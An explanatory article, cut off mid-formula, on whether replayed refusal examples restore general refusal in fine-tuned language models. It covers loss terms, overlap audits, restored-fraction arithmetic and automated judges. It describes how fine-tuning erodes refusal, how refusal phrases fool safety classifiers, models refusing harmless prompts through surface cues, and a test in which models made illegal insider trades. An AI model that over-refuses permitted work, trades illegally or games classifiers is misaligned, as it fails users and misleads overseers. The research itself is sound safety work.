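# Whether Replayed Safety Examples Teach a Language Model to Refuse Beyond Those Examples

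## What safety replay is and what it could teach a model

Safety replay (also called safety rehearsal) is the practice of mixing examples of safe behavior into the data for a later round of fine-tuning, so that a language model does not lose that behavior while it learns a new task. Most of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Developers use replay because fine-tuning a safety-trained model on new material, even if it is quite harmless, can leave the model willing to answer requests that it used to refuse. Replay is harder to evaluate than to apply, because a model that again refuses the requests in its replay set may have regained a general disposition to refuse harmful requests, or it may have learned something much narrower that happens to produce the right response to those requests.

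### Refusal training, fine-tuning and forgetting

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model gets its knowledge, including knowledge of harmful subjects, from pre-training on a large amount of text. Refusal training comes afterwards. In its simplest form, developers show the model harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the weights until it is likely to refuse. Providers also train models on preferences, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names the two usual methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate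 reward model. None of this deletes the harmful knowledge. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe refusal training as routing, in which the model keeps its internal representation of harmful content and learns to send it to a refusal instead of an answer.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized data set. It minimizes cross-entropy, which for each token of the desired response is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token after the prompt and the response so far. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, which takes a lot of computation and memory for a large model. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA.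 If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Only A and B change in training, and B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀ and run the model without extra computation, or subtract it again to restore the original weights.

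Refusal can erode under either method. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly weakened refusal somewhat less.

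Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR, the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. They updated all the weights and made five passes over the data, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used in their main runs. Qi and colleagues had found that both choices tend to make the damage worse, so these increases are probably on the high side. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to teach Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B three harmless tasks in sequence (writing code, summarizing German news, and answering science questions). Both models ended with a higher ASR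 than they began with in all six task orders. These later studies use open models of seven to nine billion parameters, and it is unknown how far the numbers apply to the largest systems.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden drop in a network's performance on earlier data when it trains on new data alone. A standard countermeasure, experience replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini et al., 2020) describes both. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) applies this approach to refusal, treating safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. The aim is for the model to learn the second task while its loss on the first stays the same.

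Qi and colleagues offered forgetting as one possible explanation, and a tension between training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless as another. If the model has lost the ability to tell which requests to refuse, the replayed examples have to teach it again, and a few hundred may cover only a small range of requests. A few hundred might be enough if the model still has the ability but something else now outweighs it.

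### The replay loss, term by term

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado write the training objective in a form that lets them switch each ingredient on or off:

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

Here f is the model in training, X and Y are the new task's prompts and desired answers, and Xᵣ and Yᵣ are the replay set's prompts and stored safe responses. The first term is cross-entropy on the task, the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second term, with weight β, is cross-entropy on the stored safe responses, and it falls as the model gives more probability to their exact words. The third term, with weight α, is the mean squared error between the model's current logits on the replay examples and Zᵣ, the logits of the starting model (the safety-trained model before the new fine-tuning). The experimenters compute Zᵣ before training by running the starting model once over each prompt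 and its stored response and saving the logits at every position.

The second and third terms use the same prompts but have different targets. Suppose a stored response opens with "Sorry", and the starting model gave that word a probability of 40%, with the rest spread over other openings, some of which lead to a compliant answer. The second term pushes that probability toward 100%, while the third holds it at 40%. Matching the starting model therefore also preserves its faults, which can be large. Before any fine-tuning, the Mistral model gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the requests that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took from HarmBench, a standard test set. They reduced the conflict on the replay prompts by keeping only harmful requests that the starting model refused.

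The idea of storing logits comes from image classification. Buzzega and colleagues stored them instead of labels because a full set of scores contains information that a label omits. For instance, a network's scores for an image of a handwritten 2 also show how much the image looks like a 3. The team compared raw logits rather than probabilities because softmax removes some of that information.

Setting the two weights to zero or one gives four cases. With both at zero, the replay set has no influence, so the result is plain fine-tuning. With β at one and α at zero, the model trains to produce the stored safe responses, which is called supervised replay or experience replay (ER). With α at one and β at zero, the model trains only to match the starting model's logits, which is called distillation replay (DER). With both at one, the model gets both signals (DER++). The cases differ considerably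 in how many harmful and harmless requests the model ends up refusing, so a description of replay training is incomplete without the weights. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added a control in which the replay examples stayed in the batches but contributed nothing to the loss, which separates the effect of the loss terms from that of the altered batching.

The contents of the replay set matter as well. Theirs held 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public data set: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They mixed these into 5,000 task examples. A developer would often prefer to replay the data from the original safety training, but model makers rarely publish it. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) gets around this by having the model write and answer safety-related requests, after which a second model flags unsafe answers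 for revision.

The strength of the replay signal depends on how the loss weights replay examples as well as on their share of the data, so two developers who both report "about 10% replay" may have trained with quite different signals. Fang and colleagues show that if a fraction r of the training examples is safety data and all examples count equally, the safety part of the loss has a weight of r/(1 − r) relative to the task part, or one ninth when r is 0.1. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the task loss and the replay loss separately within each small batch, so with β at one, a lone replay example weighs as much as all the task examples in its batch together.

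### Mixing during fine-tuning and realignment afterwards

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried mixing: they added refusal examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released to the data for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The alternative is realignment, a separate round of safety training after the task fine-tuning is finished. Guo and colleagues do this with a small number of safety examples, after fine-tuning on harmless examples has weakened the model's safety.

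Strictly speaking, only realignment restores safety, though people often describe mixing that way too. With mixing, each update can already reflect the rehearsed examples, so the model may never have lost its refusals. A good score after mixing could mean that the examples prevented the erosion, or that the model lost its old refusals and learned new ones from the replay set, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which happened. The effect of realignment is easier to trace, because an experimenter can measure the eroded model, apply the examples and measure again. Mixing also combines refusals with task data during training. If the task prompts all look alike and the rehearsed requests look different, a model could learn to distinguish them by formatting more than by harm.

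### Three hypotheses

At worst, the model may only memorize the replayed pairs of requests and refusals. Qi and colleagues point out that large networks can fit almost any data, even randomly labeled data, and that fine-tuning lets a user "hard-code" data points into the weights. Refusals can be memorized in the same way. Alssum and colleagues include in their comparison a method designed to reduce over-memorization of old tasks, so the worry is familiar in the field. If so, the loss on the replayed examples would fall while the model's behavior on everything else drifted as it would have without replay. The model should then answer harmful requests unlike the replayed ones about as often as it would after plain fine-tuning.

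A second possibility is that the model learns to refuse in response to a surface cue, a feature of wording or form that the rehearsed requests share. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training pair ties the refusal to the whole prompt, including making a video, endorsing a product and the opening "Can you help me". The paper uses the term "refusal triggers" for what remains of a harmful training prompt once the words that show harmful intent are removed. The cue could also be the form of the prompt, for example if every rehearsed request is a single short command.

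Nothing built into training favors the right rule over a superficial cue that fits the same examples. If every replay example that mentions a filing cabinet is a request to burgle one, "refuse when a filing cabinet comes up" fits the data as well as "refuse to help with burglary". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes refusal as spreading by similarity, so that training a model to refuse one harmful prompt makes it more likely to refuse prompts it processes in a similar way, including harmless ones that merely look harmful. The stored responses may also contribute to this spread. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a safe response into a refusal statement and a rationale. A model can produce a stock refusal statement without registering much about the request, but it needs some grasp of the request to give a rationale that fits.

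The surface-cue hypothesis predicts that the model will refuse a new harmful request only when it contains the cue. It also predicts that the model will refuse harmless prompts that contain the cue, which neither of the other hypotheses predicts. Only the harmless examples in the replay set penalize this over-refusal, and presumably only for the cues they contain.

In the best case, replay reactivates a general ability to refuse that fine-tuning had suppressed. Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harmful content largely in place but disturbs the late stage of computation that turns it into a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) separately concludes that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful prompts but comply more readily with requests of every kind. If that is right, the replayed examples do not need to cover the range of possible harms. Once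 they shift the model back toward refusing, it should also refuse harmful requests that resemble none of them.

Reactivation, however, can only restore refusals that the starting model already had. If a model refuses many more harmful requests after replay than the starting model did, it has learned something new from the replayed examples. For those additional refusals, the question is again whether the model memorized the examples or learned cues from them.

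| What replay does | Harmful request unlike any rehearsed one | Harmless prompt that carries a rehearsed cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorizes pairs | Answers about as often as after plain fine-tuning | Answers |
| The model learns a surface cue | Refuses only if the request carries the cue | Refuses |
| The model reactivates a general ability | Refuses about as often as the starting model | Responds as the starting model did |

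Suppose a replay set includes a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents. After replay, an experimenter tests the model with a request for a phishing email and a question about how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet with permission. A model that only memorized the replayed example answers both. A model that learned to refuse requests about filing cabinets writes the phishing email and refuses the innocent question. With reactivation, the model refuses to write the phishing email and answers the innocent question, provided that the starting model did the same.

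Real models will probably not fit just one row. Replay could reactivate refusal for some harms while refusal of others still depends on a crude cue. A cue that tracks harm closely enough, across enough topics and phrasings, is also hard to tell apart from the ability itself. An experimenter can still test how far refusal extends across topics and phrasings.

That suggests testing in order of distance from the rehearsed examples. The nearest tests use new requests from harm categories that the replay set covers, followed by requests from categories it lacks. Next are tests that present the same harm in different wording or in a new context, such as a coding exercise or a long document. Requests in languages absent from the replay set are further away, since hardly any of the rehearsed wording survives translation. Jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get an answer to a request the model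 would refuse if asked directly, come last. This order is rough, because a model could refuse a new kind of harm in familiar phrasing but miss a familiar harm that has been reworded, or the reverse. Xue and colleagues show how to grade distance along one of these dimensions, using harmless prompts. They rewrite each prompt at three levels, starting with a close paraphrase. In one example, the most distant version no longer mentions the original filing cabinet and keeps only the idea of obtaining documents safely. Tests at every distance should include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test made only of harmful prompts.

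## How to set up a test that separates memorizing from generalizing

To test a model at increasing distances from its replayed examples, an experimenter has to determine how far each test prompt is from those examples before any training begins. A request that looks new may appear word for word in the replay set, because safety test sets and safety training sets can draw on the same public collections.

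### Auditing overlap and choosing what to hold out

An overlap audit compares every test prompt with every rehearsed prompt. A script can find exact matches by ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation. To find near-duplicates, which ask for the same thing in slightly different words, the experimenter searches for shared runs of words or similar sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and then has to read the closest pairs. Finally, the experimenter sorts both sets into the same harm categories and notes which categories appear in both.

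Overlap with the training text can vary widely between test sets. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave a small model safety text late in its pre-training and later tested its refusals on three public test sets. Of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 196 overlapped with the safety text, 185 of them exactly. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of the 200 prompts in the harmful half of XSTest overlapped. Their main BeaverTails results use only the prompts that did not overlap.

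An overlap as large as the one in BeaverTails could make memorization look like generalization. Suppose a model answers 60% of harmful requests after plain fine-tuning, and replay teaches it to refuse only the exact prompts in the replay set. If 19.6% of the test prompts are in that set, the measured ASR is about 48%, and replay seems to have helped a little. The overlapping prompts are still useful if the experimenter scores them separately. If replay improves refusal much more on the overlapping prompts than on comparable clean ones, at least part of the improvement is memorization.

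An audit that checks only for exact matches can't show whether a model generalizes to new topics. *HARC* (2026), which proposes strengthening refusal by linking it to the model's internal signal for harm, includes such an audit. One of the training sets it compares shares topics with the test sets but no exact prompts. This rules out verbatim memorization, but a model could still do well on those tests and fail on an unfamiliar topic. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report no overlap audit, but they publish the code and random seed behind their replay set, so others can check it against the test sets.

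Test prompts can also leak into a model's training data long before any replay, and an audit of the replay set will not find them there. The effect of this leakage on scores is less clear. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a post on the blog aithos, reports tests of several models on a prompt published in 2023 and 200 rewordings of it, with 100 runs of each version per model. The prompt puts an AI assistant in a position to trade on inside information. Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs on the published wording and almost never on much shorter or much longer versions. Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published wording.

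The blog explains this result by inferring from training cut-off dates that the published prompt had entered the training data of these two models. However, some models with cut-off dates before the prompt's publication also do worst near the published wording. The post suggests that this wording may simply be good at eliciting the behavior, which would explain the later models' results too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of leakage, but better evidence that one wording can misrepresent how a model handles a request. Testing each request in several wordings avoids that problem whatever its cause.

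After the audit, the experimenter chooses whether to hold out prompts, harm categories, languages or attack types. Holding out a category means removing it from the replay set before training, which usually takes a separate training run. How hard the resulting test is depends on how finely the category list divides harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses SORRY-Bench, a test set with 44 risk categories grouped into four domains: hate speech, potentially inappropriate topics, assistance with crime and torts, and potentially unqualified advice. If the replay set covers 43 of those categories, it probably contains something close to the last one, so removing a whole domain makes the test much harder.

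The test set also has to be hard enough for the models' scores to differ. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzes many models' scores on public safety benchmarks and counts a response as a pass only if two automated judges both give it full marks. The pass rate is between 0.92 and 0.94 on the easiest refusal sets, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. In a follow-up by Lu and colleagues, a more fully pre-trained model refused more than 99% of AdvBench prompts whether or not it had seen the safety text, even after training meant to erode its refusals, so AdvBench could not show whether the text had helped. A quick trial with plain fine-tuning will show whether a set has this problem, because if ASR hardly rises, replay has nothing to restore on that set.

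### What to train and what to compare it with

At least three models should answer the same prompts under the same settings: the starting model, the model after plain fine-tuning, and the model after replay. The starting model is needed because a model may refuse often at the end either because it lost little or because it began high. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model trained on safety text refused 79.6% of harmful prompts before a round of preference training and 69.1% afterwards. A comparison model trained on ordinary web text went from 84.3% to 59.0%. The first model finished about 10 points higher but lost almost 15 points less, because it had started lower.

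Replay changes how a model is trained, apart from anything the model learns from the refusals. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, plain fine-tuning makes 936 updates per task, and adding the 500 replay examples raises that to 1,032. The plain runs also group examples of similar length into the same batch, unlike the replay runs. To check whether these differences matter, they ran a matched control that used the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs but dropped the replay loss. Its mean ASR was 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama, compared with 69.6% and 38.3% after plain fine-tuning. If anything, the changes in batching and updates raised ASR slightly, so they cannot explain why replay lowered it. The control covered three task orders and one seed, and they caution that small differences do not prove the two baselines equivalent.

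A matched control of this kind does not show that the benefit came from the refusals themselves, because any 500 varied examples might have kept the model closer to its old behavior. Lu and colleagues' comparison illustrates the problem, although it tested pre-training text instead of replay. After the same later training, refusal fell by 37.8 points in a model with no additional text, 32.2 in a model with additional web text, and 24.0 in a model with safety text. Safety text therefore reduced the drop in refusal by 13.8 points compared with no additional text, but ordinary web text alone reduced it by 5.6. The equivalent control for replay would fill the replay set with ordinary instructions and answers, and train on them with the same loss weight.

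The comparison should then run over several random seeds, which control data shuffling and other random parts of training, and over several task orders if there is more than one task. Order mattered far more than seed in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. Across six orders, ASR after plain fine-tuning ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. Across three seeds with the order fixed, the standard deviation was at most 2.5 points for any training method. All the methods in a comparison need the same number of seeds and task orders. *HARC* reports three seeds for its own method and one for each of the others, so readers can't tell how much the others would vary.

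The over-refusal rate and the score on the new task belong alongside ASR. The task score matters because a model that has barely learned the task may have kept its refusals only because it didn't change much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado can rule that out because Mistral's code-completion score rose from 9.8 before training to between 53.2 and 54.1 on average afterwards, with or without replay.

### The restored fraction

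ASR values from different models are hard to compare, because the models start in different places and lose different amounts. One way to put replay on a common scale is to divide what it recovered by what plain fine-tuning took away:

restored fraction = (ASR plain − ASR replay) / (ASR plain − ASR start)

A value of 0 means replay did no better than plain fine-tuning, and a value of 1 means ASR returned to its starting value. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do not report this fraction, so the values below are calculated from their mean HarmBench ASRs over three task orders. For Mistral with supervised replay, the fraction is (69.6 − 1.0) / (69.6 − 52.1), or about 3.9.

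| Model and type of replay | ASR start | ASR plain | ASR replay | Restored fraction | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 52.1% | 69.6% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B, distillation | 52.1% | 69.6% | 46.7% | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 5.8% | 38.3% | 1.2% | 1.14 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, distillation | 5.8% | 38.3% | 4.9% | 1.03 | 1.2 |

A restored fraction of 3.9, far above 1, means that replay added refusals the starting model did not give, so reactivation alone cannot account for it. The starting Mistral model gave harmful answers to 125 of the 240 test requests, and after supervised replay the average was between two and three. Distillation replay gives a fraction much closer to 1 on both models, as expected, because its loss trains the model to match the starting model.

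Supervised replay came close to the maximum possible fraction on both models, so the 1.14 does not show that it restores Llama more faithfully than Mistral. The fraction is highest when ASR after replay is zero, and for Llama that maximum is only about 1.2 because the starting model gave so few harmful answers. When a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, added refusal can hardly lower ASR, so detecting it requires harmless prompts.

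The fraction also becomes unstable when plain fine-tuning does little damage. With the combined form of replay, which uses both loss terms, Mistral finished one task order with an ASR of 6.2% and another with 8.3%. The restored fractions are about 2.9 and 8.6. The second result is worse, but its fraction is three times as high, only because plain fine-tuning had raised ASR by 5.8 points in that order, compared with 24.2 in the first. The fraction is therefore best reported alongside the three ASRs, and omitted when the erosion is only a few points.

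Even a value of exactly 1 could hide a change, because a model might refuse as many requests as it did at the start, but different ones. To check, one can take the requests that the starting model refused and the plainly fine-tuned model answered, and count how many the replayed model refuses. Others could do this count for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models, because the two have released prompts, responses and verdicts for individual test items.

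### How many prompts a claim needs

Replay often reduces ASR to zero or nearly zero, but a small test set can make that result look stronger than it is. If a model's true ASR on some kind of request is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest true ASR consistent with seeing no harmful answers, at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is close to 3/n.

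Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's HarmBench test has 240 prompts, so even if every attack failed, the true ASR could still be 1.25%. For their 60-prompt test of the model's internals, the bound is 5%. Showing that ASR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. Splitting a test by harm category also raises the bound. If 240 prompts are divided evenly among six categories, each category has 40, and a perfect result in one shows only that its ASR is probably below 7.5%.

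The bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, but no public test set is one. Five rewordings of one request also provide less information than five different requests. Similarly, running the same 240 prompts on models from three task orders does not produce 720 independent results.

The margin of error is larger for rates in the middle of the range, at about six points in either direction for an ASR near 50% on 240 prompts. Mistral's 46.7% after distillation replay is 5.4 points below the starting model's 52.1%, so its restored fraction of 1.3 may differ from 1 only by chance. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually give a narrower margin, because they answer the same requests.

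### Where automated judges go wrong

Hardly anyone reads thousands of responses by hand, so a program, usually called a judge, decides which ones count as harmful or as refusals. The crudest judge looks for set phrases. Lu and colleagues count a response as a refusal if one of ten patterns, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", appears in its first 300 characters. They checked this method against WildGuard, a language model trained to classify prompts and responses, and the two agreed on 97% to 99% of responses. They measured the protective effect of safety text as 9.3 points with keywords and 8.2 with WildGuard. Keywords seem to count refusals nearly as well as the classifier, unless both make the same mistake.

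There is good reason to think that refusal wording can mislead automated safety classifiers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) put a refusal sentence in front of harmful responses and left the harmful content unchanged. Without the added sentence, WildGuard recognized 67.4% of the responses as harmful. In 37.7% of all cases, at least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful, undoing more than half of its correct verdicts. Three neutral sentences, one of them a remark that Paris is the capital of France, did so in only 0.7%.

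WildGuard's sensitivity to refusal phrases probably comes from its training data, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". A classifier can fit such data by treating a refusal phrase as proof of safety, much as a replayed model can fit its data by treating a filing cabinet as proof of harm. Two guard models trained on a wider range of safe responses were far less sensitive to the phrases, failing about 5% of the time, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

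A judge that mistakes an apology for a refusal is especially unsuitable for evaluating replay, because supervised replay trains the model to produce refusal phrases. If the model learns to apologize and then help anyway, the judge would record a success where a test of generalization should record a failure. This error would be largest for the replayed model, so it would not cancel out in a comparison with plain fine-tuning.

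Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use WildGuard to count refusals but a different classifier, built for HarmBench, to count harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared that classifier with human labels on 596 responses. It caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Adding a refusal sentence to the front of the response changed only 0.4% of its correct detections, so apologetic wording probably doesn't explain the ASRs in the table above. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's refusal counts are more vulnerable to such wording. Feng and colleagues found that, for 51.5% of the harmful responses, at least one refusal sentence also switched WildGuard's separate label from compliance to refusal. General chat models were much worse at judging harm in Gao's test. Three small ones caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses,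 and the refusal sentence changed 39% to 88% of their correct detections.

Gao proposes correcting a reported ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Applying the same correction to all three ASRs leaves the restored fraction unchanged because the factor cancels. But precision is unlikely to be the same for all three models. The published figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged roughly 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's set, yet it flagged only 1.0% of all Mistral's responses after supervised replay. Evidently, clear refusals cause very few false alarms and most errors come from responses that are hard to classify, which a plainly fine-tuned model probably produces more often.

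*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models, most of them under attack, and finds that the judges' accuracy often falls close to chance. The labels cover only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so these were difficult cases, and the result concerns false alarms far more than missed harm. Accuracy also varied with the model and the kind of attack, so a judge's accuracy on one model's responses is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's.

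Using separate judges for safety and refusal removes some of the ambiguity. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) runs LlamaGuard on each response to detect unsafe content and WildGuard to detect refusal. The responses most worth reading are those labeled both unsafe and a refusal, or neither. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not have humans check their judges, and their study would be a good place to add that check. The readers should see a random sample from each model without knowing which model wrote what, and the responses should be long enough to show what follows an apology. Lu and colleagues stopped their main test responses after 64 tokens, which is enough to detect a refusal phrase but not always enough to see whether the model actually refused. Human readers should also be warned that refusal phrases can be misleading. When two annotators checked 80 of the responses that Gao's judges had misclassified,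 they disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the opening refusal had misled one of the annotators.

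## How few rehearsed examples bring refusal back

The size of a replay set limits how much a model can memorize from it. If a handful of examples restores refusal on hundreds of requests that were never rehearsed, the model cannot have memorized those refusals one by one. Experiments with very small replay sets are therefore a good test of the memorization hypothesis, but a weaker test of the surface-cue hypothesis.

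### A few hundred examples for a model that never learned to refuse

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) provides an early measurement of how much safety data a model needs. The researchers started with three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, which had no refusal training. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 20,000 Alpaca instruction-following examples mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from a public collection of questions that people had asked a chatbot to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into a command and write a safe response, usually a refusal.

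The test prompts included 100 malicious commands, 178 requests for hateful text, 40 commands on controversial topics, 100 harmful questions, and requests to justify physically dangerous acts. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious commands. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training data, were enough for a large drop. Scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, but with 2,000 safety examples the model also refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts.

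These models had no earlier refusals to recover, so they must have learned to refuse from the examples. When the team trained them on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the commands, they complied with harmful commands more often. They would do this if they had learned to refuse based on a surface cue. Some safe behavior did not depend on the examples, however. Even the model trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, although it argued for such claims when told to.

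### One example after harmful fine-tuning

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) take models that already have refusal training, damage them by fine-tuning, and then train them on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. This is realignment because the safety example comes after the damaging fine-tuning rather than being mixed into it.

To choose the example, they collected 256 harmful requests from 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. They then used bi-level optimization, which nests one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem trains the damaged model on a selected example. The outer problem looks for the selection whose resulting model minimizes

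D(starting model ‖ repaired model) on harmful prompts + D(damaged model ‖ repaired model) on task prompts

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favors an example that restores the starting model's responses to harmful requests, and the second favors one that doesn't affect the new task. This formula omits a further term that keeps the optimization stable. The search selected a question about how to bypass system security checks, with the reply "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The team trained each open model on this pair for 10 epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which took a minute or two of computing time on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

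They measured ASR on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning study, using the HarmBench classifier as judge. They also had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of responses to AdvBench prompts. None of the 256 candidates overlapped with either set. The table shows ASR before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and after then training on the single pair. The restored fractions are calculated from these values, with harmful fine-tuning in place of plain fine-tuning.

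| Model | ASR start | ASR after harmful fine-tuning | ASR after one example | Restored fraction | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 1.02 | 1.14 |

Heavier damage made little difference. After 1,000 harmful examples, the single pair still brought Llama to 0.0%, Mistral to 17.0% and Qwen to 10.6%. It also worked when the harmful data contained the same question about security checks paired with a harmful answer.

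The pair also undid the milder damage from training on ordinary tasks. Llama's ASR had risen to 18.5% after training on database queries, 7.6% after math problems and 30.9% after dialogue summaries. It fell to 0.0% in all three cases, and the task scores stayed the same. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so Zhang and colleagues used ten for GPT-4.1. Its ASR fell from 12.4% to 0.0% after training on database queries, and from 96.4% to 0.0% after training on 100 harmful examples.

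### What a single pair can teach

Nearly all of the knowledge of what to refuse must already have been in the damaged models. If they had only memorized the one rehearsed example, the attack success rate on the 330 other test requests would not have changed. Even if the test set had included the rehearsed request, memorizing it would have lowered the rate by only 0.3 points. Choosing the best example from 256 candidates could add at most eight bits of information.

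The final ASRs also support reactivation. All three open models trained on the same pair, but their final ASRs differed widely and fell in the same order as their starting ASRs. If the pair had taught a new habit of refusing, Mistral should have ended far below its starting ASR, as it did after supervised replay in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, though they used different test prompts, so the comparison is loose. The selection rule rewards closeness to the starting model, which may explain some of the match, but one pair can't have been tailored to three models at once. Mistral and Qwen finished slightly below their starting ASRs in every setting that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the pair probably added a few new refusals.

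Fast recovery is a sign that training hid an ability without deleting it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a parallel case in which models recovered facts instead of refusal. Some models had learned to decline questions about certain facts, and others had gone through unlearning, which tries to remove the facts. After further fine-tuning on similarly structured sentences, the models that had learned to decline recovered the facts almost completely within a few steps, while the unlearned models recovered less.

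These results don't rule out that the model learned to refuse based on a surface cue. A single pair fits many rules, such as refusing questions that begin "How can I", refusing anything about computer security, or refusing everything. The tests rule out refusing everything, because Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 7.16 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions and tasks, both before any fine-tuning and after the repair. A rule about computer security is also unlikely, because HEx-PHI covers harms from malware to fraud and child abuse. A rule based on the form of the request is harder to exclude, because the tests contain no harmless prompts written to look like harmful ones.

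The pair did change how the model worded its refusals. In a sample exchange about building a pipe bomb, the original Llama model explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model gave a short apology and then "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost the rehearsed reply. It seems to have learned this wording from the pair while still relying on its earlier training to judge what to refuse, although one printed exchange is weak evidence.

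### The gradient explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through gradients. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the rehearsed refusal becomes more likely. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix of the same shape. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple components, each with a single direction of change, and orders them by size (σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ). The share of the gradient in the first k components is

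CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

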